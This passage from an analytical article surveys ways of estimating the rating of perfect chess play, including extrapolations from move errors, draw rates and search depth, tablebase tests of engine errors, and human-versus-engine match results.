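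Continued improvement proves that earlier champions were imperfect. Stockfish 17 lost 773 pairs to its successor in the test above. An error-free player can lose a pair only on time, so unless some of these losses were on time, Stockfish 17 made a result-changing error in nearly a third of the pairs. The newer version lost 183 pairs, so it was imperfect too.

The same improvement produces a much smaller rating gain from level positions. The release announcements give no figure for ordinary openings, but the earlier experiments allow a rough estimate. The average gap from ordinary openings was about a third of the gap from moderately biased ones for Stockfish 15 against KomodoDragon, between a fifth and a third for Stockfish 16 against Torch, and just under a third for Stockfish 13 with twice as many threads. If the same proportions apply to successive versions of Stockfish, a gain of 46 points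 shrinks to roughly 9 to 15.

All those games were fast. With more time, draws become more common, so a new version can gain less. At AlphaZero's one-minute draw rate of 98 percent, a new version that won every decisive game would be only 7 rating points ahead, and one that won three-quarters of them would be between 3 and 4 points ahead. The best correspondence players drew an even larger share of their games, so a new version might gain even less at very long time limits.

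A direct test would have Stockfish 18 and 19 play many thousands of slow games from ordinary openings. With 98 percent draws, even 10,000 games would leave a margin of error of about one Elo point either way, and at one minute per move they would take years of computer time. Developers have little reason to run such a test when they can detect an improvement much sooner with biased openings.

Even then, the match would miss any errors that both versions share, which is a particular risk with engines as closely related as these.

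## Estimates from move errors, draw trends and search depth

Analysts have to estimate the rating of perfect play by extrapolating from imperfect players, because no perfect player took part in these matches. They have used trends in the size of players' errors, the draw rate and the value of searching deeper. Their estimates range from about 3200 to more than 10,000.

### Extending the line to zero error

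Regan's method starts from average error, which is like average centipawn loss but measured in pawns. Stronger players have lower average errors. Regan plots rating against error, fits a line, and reads off the rating at which the error would be zero.

Regan, Macieja and Haworth describe an early version in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*. They used Rybka 3, the leading engine of the late 2000s, to analyse games between players of similar rating, and a statistical model to estimate the error that players at each level would make on a common set of positions. It came to 0.0883 pawns per move at 2200 and 0.0572 at 2700. The best-fitting line was

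rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error

For the 2700 players, this gives 2689, and for a player with no error, 3571. The three therefore concluded that perfect play has a rating under 3600, at least by Rybka's evaluations. However, the error fell by only 0.031 pawns between 2200 and 2700, and the estimate assumes that the remaining 0.057 pawns would disappear at the same rate.

The engine was also no stronger than the best players whose moves it evaluated. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) estimated that Rybka played at 2650 to 2700 at the search depth used in the study.

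Regan later repeated the analysis with better engines and far more data. *When Data Serves Turkey* (2016) uses 2,926,802 positions from 48,416 games, with players rated from about 1050 to 2800. Komodo 10 and Stockfish 7 evaluated the moves. The fitted line accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in rating between the 36 rating levels, and with both engines it reached zero error at a rating of 3200 or slightly below.

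CCRL rated the same two engines at 3337 and 3354, both above the figure of 3200. During a broadcast of the 2016 world championship, Regan joked about computers "being rated higher than 'God'". The CCRL ratings and the figure of 3200 come from separate pools, so the comparison does not refute that figure, but Regan had another reason to distrust the raw errors.

Players seem to make larger errors when one side is ahead. Those rated 2600 lost an average of 0.06 pawns per move in level positions and 0.12 when they were three-quarters of a pawn up. It would be strange if grandmasters really played half as well with an advantage. Regan thinks that people judge differences in proportion to the size of the advantage, so he counts the same slip for less in a lopsided position. In the 2011 version, a move that lowers the evaluation from v to w, with both at zero or above, has a scaled error of

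ln(1 + v) − ln(1 + w)

Dropping from half a pawn ahead to level counts as a loss of 0.41 on this scale, while dropping from two pawns ahead to one and a half counts as a loss of 0.18.

With scaled errors, the 2016 data put zero error near a rating of 3400. The fit was slightly better than the first, which was already excellent. Regan points out that he could have stopped at the first fit and announced, based on nearly three million positions, that perfect play is rated 3200. A good fit among human players is therefore weak evidence for the rating at which the line reaches zero error.

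The estimate also depends on whether the fitted line is straight or curved. In *A Strange Horizon* (2019), which used 10.6 million moves, a straight line through the scaled errors reached zero below 3300, and a quadratic curve reached it at about 3500. Regan's 2025 University at Buffalo notes give 3193 for a straight line fitted to games from the second half of 2024, and about 3500 for a curve fitted to games from January 2025.

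The same notes contain a much higher figure from Titled Tuesday, Chess.com's blitz event for titled players, where zero error corresponded to a rating above 4600. Regan suggests that this may mean about 3800, since blitz lowers the quality of play by over 600 points and Chess.com's ratings run at least 200 points higher than FIDE's. Together, these corrections are four times as large as the change from scaling in 2016.

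In March 2024, FIDE raised all ratings below 2000, changing 1000 to 1400 and adjusting the rest to fit, according to other University at Buffalo notes by Regan. A line fitted partly to weak players' ratings now has a different slope, even though the players' moves have not changed.

### What zero error means

A commenter on the 2016 post, clumma, objected that extending the line to zero error gives the rating of the judging engine rather than that of a perfect player. Someone who always chose the engine's top-ranked move would have an average error of zero, even when that move was wrong.

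Regan accepted part of this, saying that the figure is most precisely an estimate of perfect play as judged by the engine. But he put the engines' strength in the mode he used at only about 3000, below the figures of 3200 and 3400. He added that using stronger engines had generally lowered the estimate, the opposite of what we would expect from clumma's reading.

The reply creates another problem. A copy of the engine in the same mode would have zero error and a rating of about 3000, but the line gives a player with zero error a rating of 3200 or 3400, so it is wrong for at least that player. It would also be wrong for a perfect player, whose measured error would be above zero because the engine would sometimes mistakenly mark down a perfect move. Once players are stronger than the engine, their measured error should stop falling and might even rise.

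In the comments on *Truth From Zero?*, Regan reports that in AlphaZero's ten published wins against Stockfish, Komodo chose a different move from AlphaZero's about 40 percent of the time and gave AlphaZero an average error of 0.019 pawns. Some of that error may have been Komodo's rather than AlphaZero's, and the measurement cannot separate the two.

Regan's other measure is how often a player chooses the engine's first choice. The rate is about 35 percent for novices and close to 60 percent for world champions. In *Estimated Elo Perfect Play*, Regan says the rate rises by a little under 1.5 percentage points for every 100 rating points. At that pace, a player rated about 2780 who agrees with the engine 60 percent of the time would need roughly another 2,700 points to reach full agreement, which puts perfect play well above 5000.

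Estimates based on errors and on agreement with the engine differ so much because many moves that differ from the engine's choice are almost as good. On the raw 2016 line, a player rated 2800 makes less than a fifth of the error of a player rated 1050, so little error is left to remove. But the same player still disagrees with the engine on about 40 percent of moves.

Full agreement is a poor definition of perfection, since strong engines agree with one another only about 75 percent of the time. If 75 percent is the target, the same arithmetic gives a rating of about 4000. Regan finds this estimate more plausible in his 2025 notes, and it falls within the range of 3500 to 4000 he considers reasonable.

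The method still fails when curves replace straight lines. *A Strange Horizon* found that a quadratic fitted the agreement data better than a line once the data included the weakest and strongest players. But that curve peaks at a rating of 3000, at just under 75 percent agreement, and then falls, giving a player who agreed with the engine on every move a rating of about 1950. Another formula fitted nearly perfectly but had a maximum rating of 2860, which Carlsen exceeded from January 2013 to June 2015.

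In 2025, Regan concluded that his data lose resolution above a rating of about 3100. In the mode he uses, the engines play at roughly 3100 to 3200, and beyond that level he cannot tell a player's mistakes from the engine's. The method still works for its main purpose, distinguishing human from computer play in suspected cheating cases. He writes that any figure above 3100 needs support from other evidence, and all his published estimates of perfect play are above 3100.

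### Extending the draw rate to 100 percent

If chess is a draw, two perfect players will always draw. Jeremy Rutman therefore looked for the rating at which evenly matched players would draw every game. In *God's Chess Rating* (2021), he plotted the draw rates of humans and engines against their ratings and fitted a straight line, which reached 100 percent at 5237. He also extended the past growth in engine ratings and projected that computers would reach that rating in 2059.

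Rutman calls 5237 a lower bound because he expects the draw rate to flatten as it approaches 100 percent. In the Lichess forum thread *is there a maximum theoretical elo*, he adds that engines are still rated too low to show this flattening.

The straight line cannot hold above a rating of 5237, where it predicts draw rates over 100 percent. Glickman's fitted model of correspondence chess gives draw rates of 41.6 percent at 1500 and 95 percent at 2500. A straight line through those two points reaches 100 percent at about 2590, but the model gives 96 percent there and 99 percent at 3000. The model never reaches 100 percent, because each rating point multiplies the odds of a draw by a constant factor. If human and engine draw rates behave the same way, no rating corresponds to 100 percent draws, and the rating at which a straight line reaches that level has no special meaning.

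The estimate also depends heavily on the pool. The same procedure gives 2590 for correspondence players and 5237 for Rutman's mixture of humans and engines.

Mixing rating pools can make the estimate too high as well as too low. If humans rated 2700 drew 60 percent of their games and engines rated 3300 drew 75 percent, the line through these points would reach 100 percent at 4300. But if the engines' ratings were 200 points too high relative to the human scale, about the gap between CCRL and TCEC ratings for the same engines in 2017, the engines would belong at 3100 and the line would reach 100 percent at about 3770. Nobody knows the true offset, so 5237 is not a safe lower bound.

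The choice of openings distorts estimates from draw rates even more. A line fitted to the TCEC superfinals since 2015 shows the draw rate falling as the engines improved, which would imply that perfect players never draw. But in Pohl's test with the Balsa openings, Stockfish 15 and KomodoDragon drew 94 percent of their games, which would suggest that the ceiling is very close.

Engines also draw more often when they have more time. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Match Statistics*, the draw rate on CEGT, another engine rating list, was 31 percent when engines had four minutes for 40 moves and 41 percent when they had two hours.

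These choices may explain why estimates of this kind have changed so much. Graham Laight, a contributor to the forum thread *Chess is a Draw*, had always expected a maximum rating well over 4000, based on old charts of draw rates. After seeing one new result, he wrote that the maximum would be about 3700 if other events confirmed that result.

A high draw rate at one level may also be weak evidence about the levels above it. A contributor to *The rating of a perfect player*, a Chess.com thread, points out that players rated around 2700 often draw with one another, yet the top engines score almost 100 percent against them. Before engines existed, an estimate of elite players' distance from perfect play based on their draw rate would have been far too small.

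### Extending the search

A perfect player could look ahead to the end of every possible game. The third approach therefore measures how much stronger an engine gets when it searches one ply (half-move) deeper, and extrapolates that gain to the length of a whole game.

In 2013, Diogo Ferreira published an experiment in which the engine Houdini 1.5a played 24,000 games against itself at search depths from 6 to 20 plies. Each additional ply added about 66.3 rating points. Ferreira estimated the engine's rating at 2894 when it searched 20 plies, based on a comparison with grandmasters.

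A typical human game lasts about 40 moves per side, or 80 plies. Searching to that depth, 60 plies deeper than Houdini did, would add 60 × 66.3 = 3,978 points, for a rating of 6,872. Games between computers last about 64 moves per side, and searching to 128 plies would give a rating of 10,054. The estimate therefore differs by more than 3,000 points depending on whether human or computer games set the length.

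Neither depth guarantees perfect play. Some games last much longer than average, and an engine that reports a depth of 80 plies drops most lines well before that depth and follows a few beyond it. The weakest assumption is that the gain would stay at 66 points per ply over another 60 or 108 plies. Experiments with thinking time show that the gain shrinks.

Andreas Strangmueller ran the best-known of these in October 2016. He had Komodo 9.3 play itself, with one copy getting twice as much time as the other, for 3,000 games at each time limit. In the first match, the copy with less time had 20 seconds per game plus 0.2 seconds per move. He then doubled the base time and the increment for each new match. The last column below comes from the wins and losses listed on the Chess Programming Wiki.

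| Seconds per game (faster and slower copy) | Gain from doubling | Draw rate | Share of decisive games won by the slower copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 144 | 49% | 89% |
| 20 and 40 | 133 | 54% | 90% |
| 40 and 80 | 112 | 58% | 87% |
| 80 and 160 | 101 | 63% | 88% |
| 160 and 320 | 93 | 65% | 88% |
| 320 and 640 | 73 | 70% | 85% |
| 640 and 1,280 | 59 | 73% | 81% |
| 1,280 and 2,560 | 51 | 77% | 81% |

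Over the first five doublings, the gain fell by a third, almost entirely because draws became more common. The slower copy's share of the decisive games hardly changed. Extra time did not become clearly less useful in decisive games until the last three matches.

The eight doublings added 766 points in total. Kai Laskos matched the longest time limit to a CCRL rating of 3260 in *Doubling of time control*, the thread where Strangmueller announced the results. Elsewhere he roughly extrapolated the shrinking gains to a rating limit of 4400 to 4800. His own tests with Houdini, Komodo and Stockfish had given similar values.

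Other curves fit the same eight figures. If each new doubling adds 86 percent as much as the one before, the average ratio in the experiment, all future doublings add about 320 points and the limit is near 3580. The contributor Ajedrecista fitted a Gompertz curve, an S-shaped curve that levels off, and found a total gain of at most 863 points. That is only 97 points more than the gain at the longest time limit, so the maximum would be about 3360, almost exactly the rating Stockfish 7 already had on CCRL's list. If the gains later shrink more slowly than in the experiment, the limit could be far above 4800.

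Eight doublings are too few to choose between these curves. An engine that examines a billion positions would need about 118 more doublings to examine every possible chess position once. Solving the game might take far fewer doublings, but still many more than anyone has measured. Another contributor to *Estimated Elo Perfect Play* objected that strength might jump, or drop, once a program could search the whole game.

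Agreement between estimates can be misleading. One member in the same thread had reached 4000 to 4800, much the same range as Laskos, without using any information about chess. The member assumed a standard deviation of 400 points and a playing field ten or twelve standard deviations wide.

### Newer engines and the long-run trend

Newer engines gain much less from extra time. *Time odds matches*, last updated in October 2021, reports 35,750 games from balanced openings, including matches in which one copy of an engine had twice as long per move as the other. These are some of the gains in rating points:

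| Engine | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 seconds | 4 to 8 seconds | 8 to 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 |
| Wasp 1.02 | 2900 | 120 | 106 | 89 | 71 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 |
| KomodoDragon 2.5 | 3650 | 52 | 43 | 35 | 24 |
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 |

Stockfish 14 drew between 83 and 89 percent of these games, and Fruit drew 36 to 44 percent. A doubling was worth three to eight times as much to Fruit as to Stockfish 14, so its value depends heavily on the engine. The last two figures for Stockfish 14 probably rose by chance.

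These results contradict the idea that each extra ply adds the same number of rating points. Stockfish 14 searched 28.6 plies deep on average with one processor core and 37.1 with 20. At Ferreira's rate, the extra 8.5 plies would add about 565 points. But giving the engine sixteen times as much thinking time, a similar increase in computation, made it only about 114 points stronger.

Even for one engine, the gain from extra speed depends on the time control. *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest* (2023), a copy of data from the Stockfish project, reports that a 1 percent increase in speed adds 2.10 points in ten-second games and 1.43 points in one-minute games.

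In the forum thread *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass (2026) wrote that top engines now gain almost nothing when their speed doubles, whereas they once gained about 70 points. He gave no measurements. Another contributor replied that if this were true at every speed, repeatedly halving an engine's time would not weaken it. Blass's claim can therefore hold only at long enough time limits. In Strangmueller's test with Stockfish 13, the gain was 20 points at one minute per game with ordinary openings, but that engine is now several versions old.

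Over the longer history of computer chess, there is no sign that progress is slowing or that ratings are nearing a ceiling. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared the ratings and computing power of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, when computing power grew by a factor of about 100 million. Each tenfold increase was associated with 242 more rating points, or about 73 per doubling, and computing power accounted for 88 percent of the variation in ratings. If the straight line that fits these data continued, raising the best rating in the study from 3547 to 5000 would take about a million times as much computing power.

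However, Thompson and colleagues compared different programs, whereas the doubling experiments gave one program more time. Computers and chess programs improved together, so part of the line's slope probably comes from better software. The paper cites a study according to which a modern engine on an ordinary 1994 computer would have reached Kasparov's level, years before Deep Blue did so on a supercomputer. For sixteen times as much computing power, the line predicts a gain of about 290 points, more than twice what Stockfish 14 gained.

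The ratings up to 2006 come from games between computers and humans, and the later ones come from the World Computer Chess Championship. An error in joining the two scales would change the slope of the line.

### Why the estimates differ by thousands of points

| Method | Estimate | Rating scale | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw move errors, 2016 | 3200 or less | FIDE | Zero error means agreement with the judging engine |
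| Scaled move errors, 2016 | About 3400 | FIDE | The choice of scaling moves the answer by 200 points |
| Scaled move errors with a curve, 2019 | About 3500 | FIDE | The human data stop at about 2800 |
| Full agreement with an engine | Above 5000 | FIDE | Strong engines agree with one another only about 75% of the time |
| Draw rates on a straight line | 5237 or more | Humans and engines combined | The draw rate cannot keep rising in a straight line |
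| Search to 80 plies | 6872 | Houdini, anchored to grandmasters | The gain per ply shrinks |
| Search to 128 plies | 10,054 | Houdini, anchored to grandmasters | The gain per ply shrinks |
| Gain per doubling, Gompertz curve | About 3360 | CCRL | The curve levels off by design |
| Gain per doubling, Laskos | 4400–4800 | CCRL | Eight doublings fit many curves |
| Computing power, 1957–2019 | No visible ceiling | Human and computer events combined | Hardware gets credit for better software |

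Much of the disagreement comes from how far the methods extrapolate. They all fit their own samples of players reasonably well, but perfect play lies hundreds or thousands of rating points beyond those samples, where a slightly different curve gives a very different estimate.

The three estimates also describe different players. Regan's is the rating of a player who agrees with a particular engine, Rutman's is for one who always draws with an equal opponent, and Ferreira's is for one who sees to the end of the game. This last player makes no errors, and its rating depends heavily on its opponents and on how it chooses between drawing moves.

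Laskos came to the same view. By November 2020, he had also suggested that at a CCRL rating of 3700 to 3800, Komodo would stop gaining from extra time and would draw every game against itself. Then Martin Luzian pointed out in the later pages of *Doubling of time control* that Stockfish 12 had already reached about 3700 on the blitz list, losing 13 of 1,390 games. Laskos replied that he would no longer give a general limit for "the perfect engine". He wrote that against imperfect engines, a player that set enough traps might have no rating limit, while one that only followed a complete tablebase might rate below many ordinary engines.

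One way to compare the estimates is to convert them into results against a current engine. Stockfish 17.1 is rated 3792 on CCRL's blitz list. If all the estimates used that scale, a perfect player rated 4400 would draw about one game in 17 against it and win the rest. A player rated 4800 would draw about one in 170, one at Rutman's 5237 about one in 2,000, and one at 6872 fewer than one in 20 million.

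The last figure is very hard to believe if chess is a draw, because Stockfish would have to make a losing mistake in practically every game. Even 4400 is incompatible with Regan's assumption that Stockfish can score 25 percent against anyone. The estimates below 3792 fail because they would rate Stockfish above a perfect player on this scale. An error-free player that never sets problems could be rated below Stockfish, but a best-exploiting player could not.

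## Engines tested on endgames where perfect play is known

Nobody knows the perfect moves for a full board, so none of the estimates of a perfect player's rating could use them. In endings with seven pieces or fewer, including kings, tablebases give the true result of every move, so researchers can count the engine errors that change the result.

### Building a tablebase

A program builds a tablebase by listing every legal arrangement of a given set of pieces, with each side to move, and working backwards from the checkmates.

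Before solving an ending, the program must solve the endings that captures and promotions lead to. Lichess' *Op1*, a blog post from February 2026, gives the order for eight pieces. Captures lead to seven-piece endings, which are already solved. The program starts with the eight-piece endings without pawns, then solves those with one pawn, where promotion leads to a pawnless ending, and continues up to six pawns. Considering only promotions to a queen would save most of the work but give some positions the wrong result.

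revoof, in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, credits Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man with the first free tablebase for all seven-piece endings, which they finished in 2018. It covers about 4.2 × 10^14 positions. There are about 90 times as many with eight pieces, and Lichess does not expect complete eight-piece tables soon.

It does offer a partial set, computed by Marc Bourzutschky, for positions where a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until something is captured, which greatly reduces the number of endings to solve. The set contains only 1.3 percent of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that occur in real games. Every game starts with eight such pairs, and at least one often survives.

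*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2017) used tablebases to label errors in human games because engine evaluations cannot do so reliably. A tablebase shows which move was the error, while even a lost game pair proves only that the engine made an error somewhere.

Tablebases also reveal errors in drawn games. Lichess describes an eight-piece position from a 1976 game between Petrosian and Korchnoi and a nine-piece position from a 2023 game between Michael Adams and Hannes Stefansson. White was winning in both positions, but the games ended in draws, so each game contained at least one error that changed the result.

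### Leela's errors with three, four and five pieces

*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) tested Leela Chess Zero on nine small endings. Leela chose one move in every distinct position where the choice could change the result. Any move that kept a win counted as correct, even if it was not the fastest. Haque's 2021 thesis of the same title, from the same project, adds a harder ending, king, queen and rook against king and queen. A random 1 percent sample of that ending gave 683,022 won positions and 147,694 drawn ones.

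The table shows the share of positions in which Leela made a result-changing error. The four-piece figures combine 20.6 million positions from six endings.

| Nodes searched per move | Four pieces | Five pieces, won positions | Five pieces, drawn positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 0.23% | 1.14% | 5.19% |
| 400 | 0.0035% | 0.040% | 0.297% |
| 800 | 0.0012% | 0.025% | 0.170% |
| 1,600 | 0.0004% | 0.011% | 0.105% |

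In the four-piece endings, the network alone made 47,581 errors. Searching 400 nodes reduced this to 714, and searching 1,600 nodes reduced it to 89, or about one error in 232,000 positions. In the three-piece endings, the network made five errors in 54,031 positions without search, and none with any amount of search.

Training mattered as much as search. An early version of the network, after 60 updates, chose a wrong move in 10 percent of the four-piece positions. With a 1,600-node search, it still erred in 0.39 percent, more often than the fully trained network did without search.

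Drawn positions were much harder than won ones in the five-piece ending, but won positions were harder in many of the four-piece endings. Without search, the network also tended to make more errors in types of position that were rare within an ending, even when the win took only a few moves. Search corrected the errors in short wins, and the remaining errors came in positions where mate was further away.

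In one of Haque's examples, the search first misses a win and then finds it. Each side has a king and one pawn, and White wins by pushing the pawn two squares. Both pawns then promote, and White wins the new black queen with a series of checks. The network's evaluation showed the win only at the fifteenth half-move of this line. Until the search got that far, at about 2,200 nodes, it rated a drawing king move slightly higher than the pawn move. From 2,700 nodes on, it chose the pawn move.

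More search can also make an engine's choice worse for a while. In one five-piece position, Leela ranked a winning move first for the first 36 nodes, then switched to moves that only drew, and did not return to a winning move until about 80,000 nodes. Yet in the position with the longest win in that ending, 131 half-moves from mate, it ranked a winning move first from the start. The length of a win therefore doesn't reliably indicate how hard its first move is to find, although Leela would still have had to play the remaining moves correctly.

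### Stockfish with and without tablebases

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared the two engines on 18.4 million positions from 17 endings with three to five pieces. Without search, Stockfish 15.1 made errors in 1.47 percent of won positions and 1.67 percent of drawn ones. Leela's rates were 1.32 and 1.07 percent. Both engines made far fewer errors when allowed to search 400 nodes in four sets of positions where they had differed most, and Leela still made fewer than Stockfish.

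These figures greatly understate Stockfish's strength. Its network is small and fast because the engine relies on searching huge numbers of positions, and it can search 400 nodes in less than a thousandth of a second. Sadmine and colleagues also set both engines to a nominal rating of 2850. If they used Stockfish's setting for weaker play, which sometimes makes it choose a worse move, that setting caused some of the errors. Their error rates also can't be compared with Leela's in the table above, because they include endings such as king and bishop against king, where no move can lose.

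A better test of Stockfish at full strength is a match between a copy with tablebases and a copy without them. According to *Useful data*, tablebases for up to six pieces added 14 to 17 rating points to Stockfish versions 6 to 11. They added 7 to 11 points to versions 12 to 14, the first with neural networks, and only 2.7 to version 15. Each side had ten seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move, and the openings were biased.

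The gain has since become almost too small to measure. *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test* (Uski, 2025) quotes a gain of 1.26 points, plus or minus 1.46, for version 17.1 over 50,000 games at the same speed. *7 piece tablebase gain for Stockfish* (Uski, 2025) reports a gain of 1.77 points, plus or minus 1.53, over 38,184 games at one minute per game plus 0.6 seconds per move. Contributors disagree about whether the second test used six-piece or seven-piece tables.

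If Stockfish often spoiled these endings, the copy with tablebases would exploit the errors and avoid making its own. The tiny gain suggests that such errors now rarely decide games, even very fast ones. But the result does not measure errors made earlier, with more pieces on the board. The contributor Joerg Oster pointed out that the biased openings may also have settled many games before the tablebases could help.

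An older test of a development version of Stockfish 10, also in *Useful data*, separates the gains by number of pieces. Four-piece tables added nothing measurable, five-piece tables added about 9 points, and six-piece tables added another 11. The engine then still had trouble with five- and six-piece endings, but not with smaller ones.

### A perfect player in drawn five-piece endings

In October 2016, Kai Laskos used solved endings to test how an error-free player would be rated. The thread *Perfect play* describes a tournament in which four copies of Stockfish played from drawn five-piece positions, by analogy with a drawn starting position in chess. One copy had tablebases and searched 20,000 nodes per move. In such positions, according to Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*, the engine uses the tables to discard every move that worsens the result and then searches the rest. The other three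 copies had no tablebases and searched 20,000, 40,000 or 80,000 nodes per move. Each pair played 2,000 games.

| Player | Wins, draws and losses against the error-free player | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 nodes | 0, 1,999, 1 | 9.7 |
| 20,000 nodes with tablebases (error-free) | – | 6.7 |
| 40,000 nodes | 0, 1,992, 8 | 4.6 |
| 20,000 nodes | 0, 1,974, 26 | 0 |

Between 98 and 99 percent of each player's games were draws, and all the players' ratings were within ten points of each other. The error-free player lost none of its 6,000 games and beat every opponent at least once, yet it finished 3 points below a player that made errors. The margins of error were just under one point, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

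The copy with 80,000 nodes overtook the error-free player by doing better against the two weaker copies. It had 102 more wins than losses against them, while the error-free player had 34 more wins than losses. It probably did better because it searched four times as many nodes and was better at choosing drawing moves that were difficult for its opponents to answer.

Laskos concluded that a particular error-free player has a definite rating, close to the top of the list. The experiment supports this for opponents that rarely go wrong in positions where most games are easy to draw. But another contributor, syzygy, pointed out that a position in which one side has made no errors may be a dead draw that a player rated 2000 could hold, or one that only someone stronger than Carlsen could. Five-piece draws picked without regard to difficulty include too many easy ones to show how an error-free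 player would do from the normal starting position.

The results differ when every error loses the game. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar test in Go, using 120 solved endgame positions that White wins by half a point. An exact solver playing White beat KataGo in all 120. When KataGo played White and searched 100 nodes per move, it won 109 and lost 11. In separate tests, raising the search to more than 100,000 nodes improved results only slightly and inconsistently, and KataGo still missed the right move in many positions. In Laskos's chess test, by contrast, quadrupling the search reduced the losses to the error-free player from 26 to 1.

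### From errors per move to errors per game

A low error rate per move can still produce a fair number of flawed games. If an engine makes a result-changing error with probability e on each move, and the errors are independent, it gets through n moves without one with probability

(1 − e)^n

With 1,600 nodes, Leela erred in 0.0278 percent of all five-piece positions. Over 40 moves where an error is possible, its chance of making none is 0.999722^40, or 98.9 percent. The network alone, with an error rate of 1.86 percent, would play only 47 percent of such games without an error. To play 60 moves without an error in 99 games out of 100, an engine can make at most about one error in 6,000 moves.

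The independence assumption is unrealistic because difficult moves tend to occur in the same games. Suppose an engine errs on 0.1 percent of its moves on average. If every move carries the same risk, 96.1 percent of its 40-move games contain no errors. But if one game in 50 is difficult, with a 5 percent risk on every move, and the other games carry no risk, the average error rate is the same and 98.3 percent of games contain no errors.

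Human errors also depend heavily on the position. Anderson and colleagues studied positions with up to six pieces from online games and international tournaments, and found that a position's difficulty predicted errors much better than the player's rating or remaining time. The average error rate across all positions in an ending may therefore differ considerably from the rate in games, where opponents can steer towards difficult positions.

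### From a few pieces to a full board

With few pieces, a search can often reach a mate or a decisive promotion. In the king-and-pawn example, a player has at most about ten legal moves before either pawn promotes, so Leela could search 15 half-moves ahead with a couple of thousand nodes. A middlegame position has about 35 legal moves and may be a hundred half-moves from the end. For this reason, we would expect more errors on a full board for the same amount of search.

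It is unclear how quickly errors increase as pieces are added. At 1,600 nodes, Leela's error rate was about 64 times higher in the five-piece ending than in the four-piece ones. The rate can't keep growing that fast, because it would exceed 100 percent with seven pieces. Haque picked the five-piece ending partly for its difficulty, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of adding a piece. In the study by Sadmine and colleagues, Stockfish without search did slightly better with five pieces, making errors in 1.4 percent of won positions, compared with 1.6 percent with four. Most of those five-piece endings gave White a large material advantage, which left many ways to win.

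There are also reasons to expect fewer errors in real games. The tablebase studies used every legal arrangement of the pieces, or a random sample, so they include many positions that hardly ever arise in play, whereas engines train largely on positions from games. Haque and colleagues also left out positions where no error was possible. In tournaments, both engines search far more than 1,600 nodes.

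Engines still cannot play some endings perfectly, even when they search much longer. In *Truth From Zero?*, Regan notes that some seven-piece wins take over 500 moves, many of which no engine would find without tablebases. Under the fifty-move rule, however, the longest of these wins are draws because they need hundreds of moves without a capture or pawn move, so an engine that misses one does not get a worse result in tournament play.

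A correct move can be hard to confirm in positions that tablebases don't cover. In *Tablebase suggestion*, Ajedrecista (2026) gave Stockfish 18 a ten-piece ending in which White seemed to have only one drawing move. Stockfish found it and scored the position as exactly level. As it searched deeper, it lowered its evaluation to −0.30 pawns, then returned to level after examining 785 million positions, without changing its preferred move. Ajedrecista's own analysis supports the draw, but no tablebase covers the position.

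## Elite humans against engines, on level terms and at material odds

A best-exploiting player would score at least as well against any human as the strongest engine does, because it could play the engine's moves. Elite humans are therefore at least as far below the best possible play as they are below the engine. Level games no longer measure the gap between humans and engines well, because the engine wins nearly all of them. Games at material odds, where the engine starts without one or more pieces, are closer and so measure it better.

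### Level matches

| Year | Human | Program | Score (human first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Kasparov | Deep Thought | 2–0 |
| 1996 | Kasparov | Deep Blue | 4–2 |
| 1997 | Kasparov | Deep Blue | 2.5–3.5 |
| 2002 | Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4–4 |
| 2003 | Kasparov | Deep Junior | 3–3 |
| 2005 | Adams | Hydra | 0.5–5.5 |
| 2006 | Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 2–4 |

Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, was the first machine to win a match against a reigning world champion under tournament conditions. In 2002 and 2003, the best players could still draw matches against programs running on commercially available computers. The series of major matches ended with the 2006 defeat of Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion. He drew four of the six games, and the score corresponds to a gap of only about 120 rating points, but only the programs improved after that.

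Later games on level terms were mostly fast and informal. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* reports that grandmaster Andrew Tang scored 4 points in 44 games, with one win and six draws, against an early version of Leela running on an ordinary graphics card. That score corresponds to a rating gap of exactly 400 points under the Elo formula. The Stockfish team now describes its engine as stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware.

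### What a gap of several hundred points predicts

| Rating gap | Human's expected points per 100 games | Draws per 100 games if the human never wins |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 9.1 | 18 |
| 600 | 3.1 | 6 |
| 800 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Carlsen is rated about 950 points below Stockfish, so he could expect to score 0.4 points per 100 games. If Stockfish belongs about 200 points lower on the human scale, as the TCEC ratings from 2017 would suggest, the gap is about 750 points and he could expect 1.3 points.

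Because humans and engines have played so few direct games, researchers often place an engine on the human scale through a chain of comparisons. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) matched Leela, searching 1,500 nodes per move, against Stockfish 13, searching 60,000. Leela scored 59 percent, plus or minus 3, which puts it about 63 points ahead. The paper then used someone else's estimate of Stockfish's rating on the human scale to place Leela at around 3050. The match's margin of error is only about 20 points either way, but any error in the Stockfish estimate shifts Leela's rating by the same amount.

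The formula is also doubtful at such lopsided scores, where it differs noticeably from FIDE's conversion table. A human who played purely for a draw might do better than either predicts. A short match would hardly settle this, because a player with a 2 percent chance of drawing each game and no chance of winning would lose a 20-game match 20–0 about two-thirds of the time. With a 6 percent chance of drawing, the player would still lose every game in more than a quarter of matches.

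All these figures still imply that the best humans would lose almost every game. A newspaper article excerpted in ChessBase's *WSJ on odds chess match Nakamura vs Komodo* predicted the same for Carlsen, then world champion.

### Why grandmasters draw with each other and lose to engines

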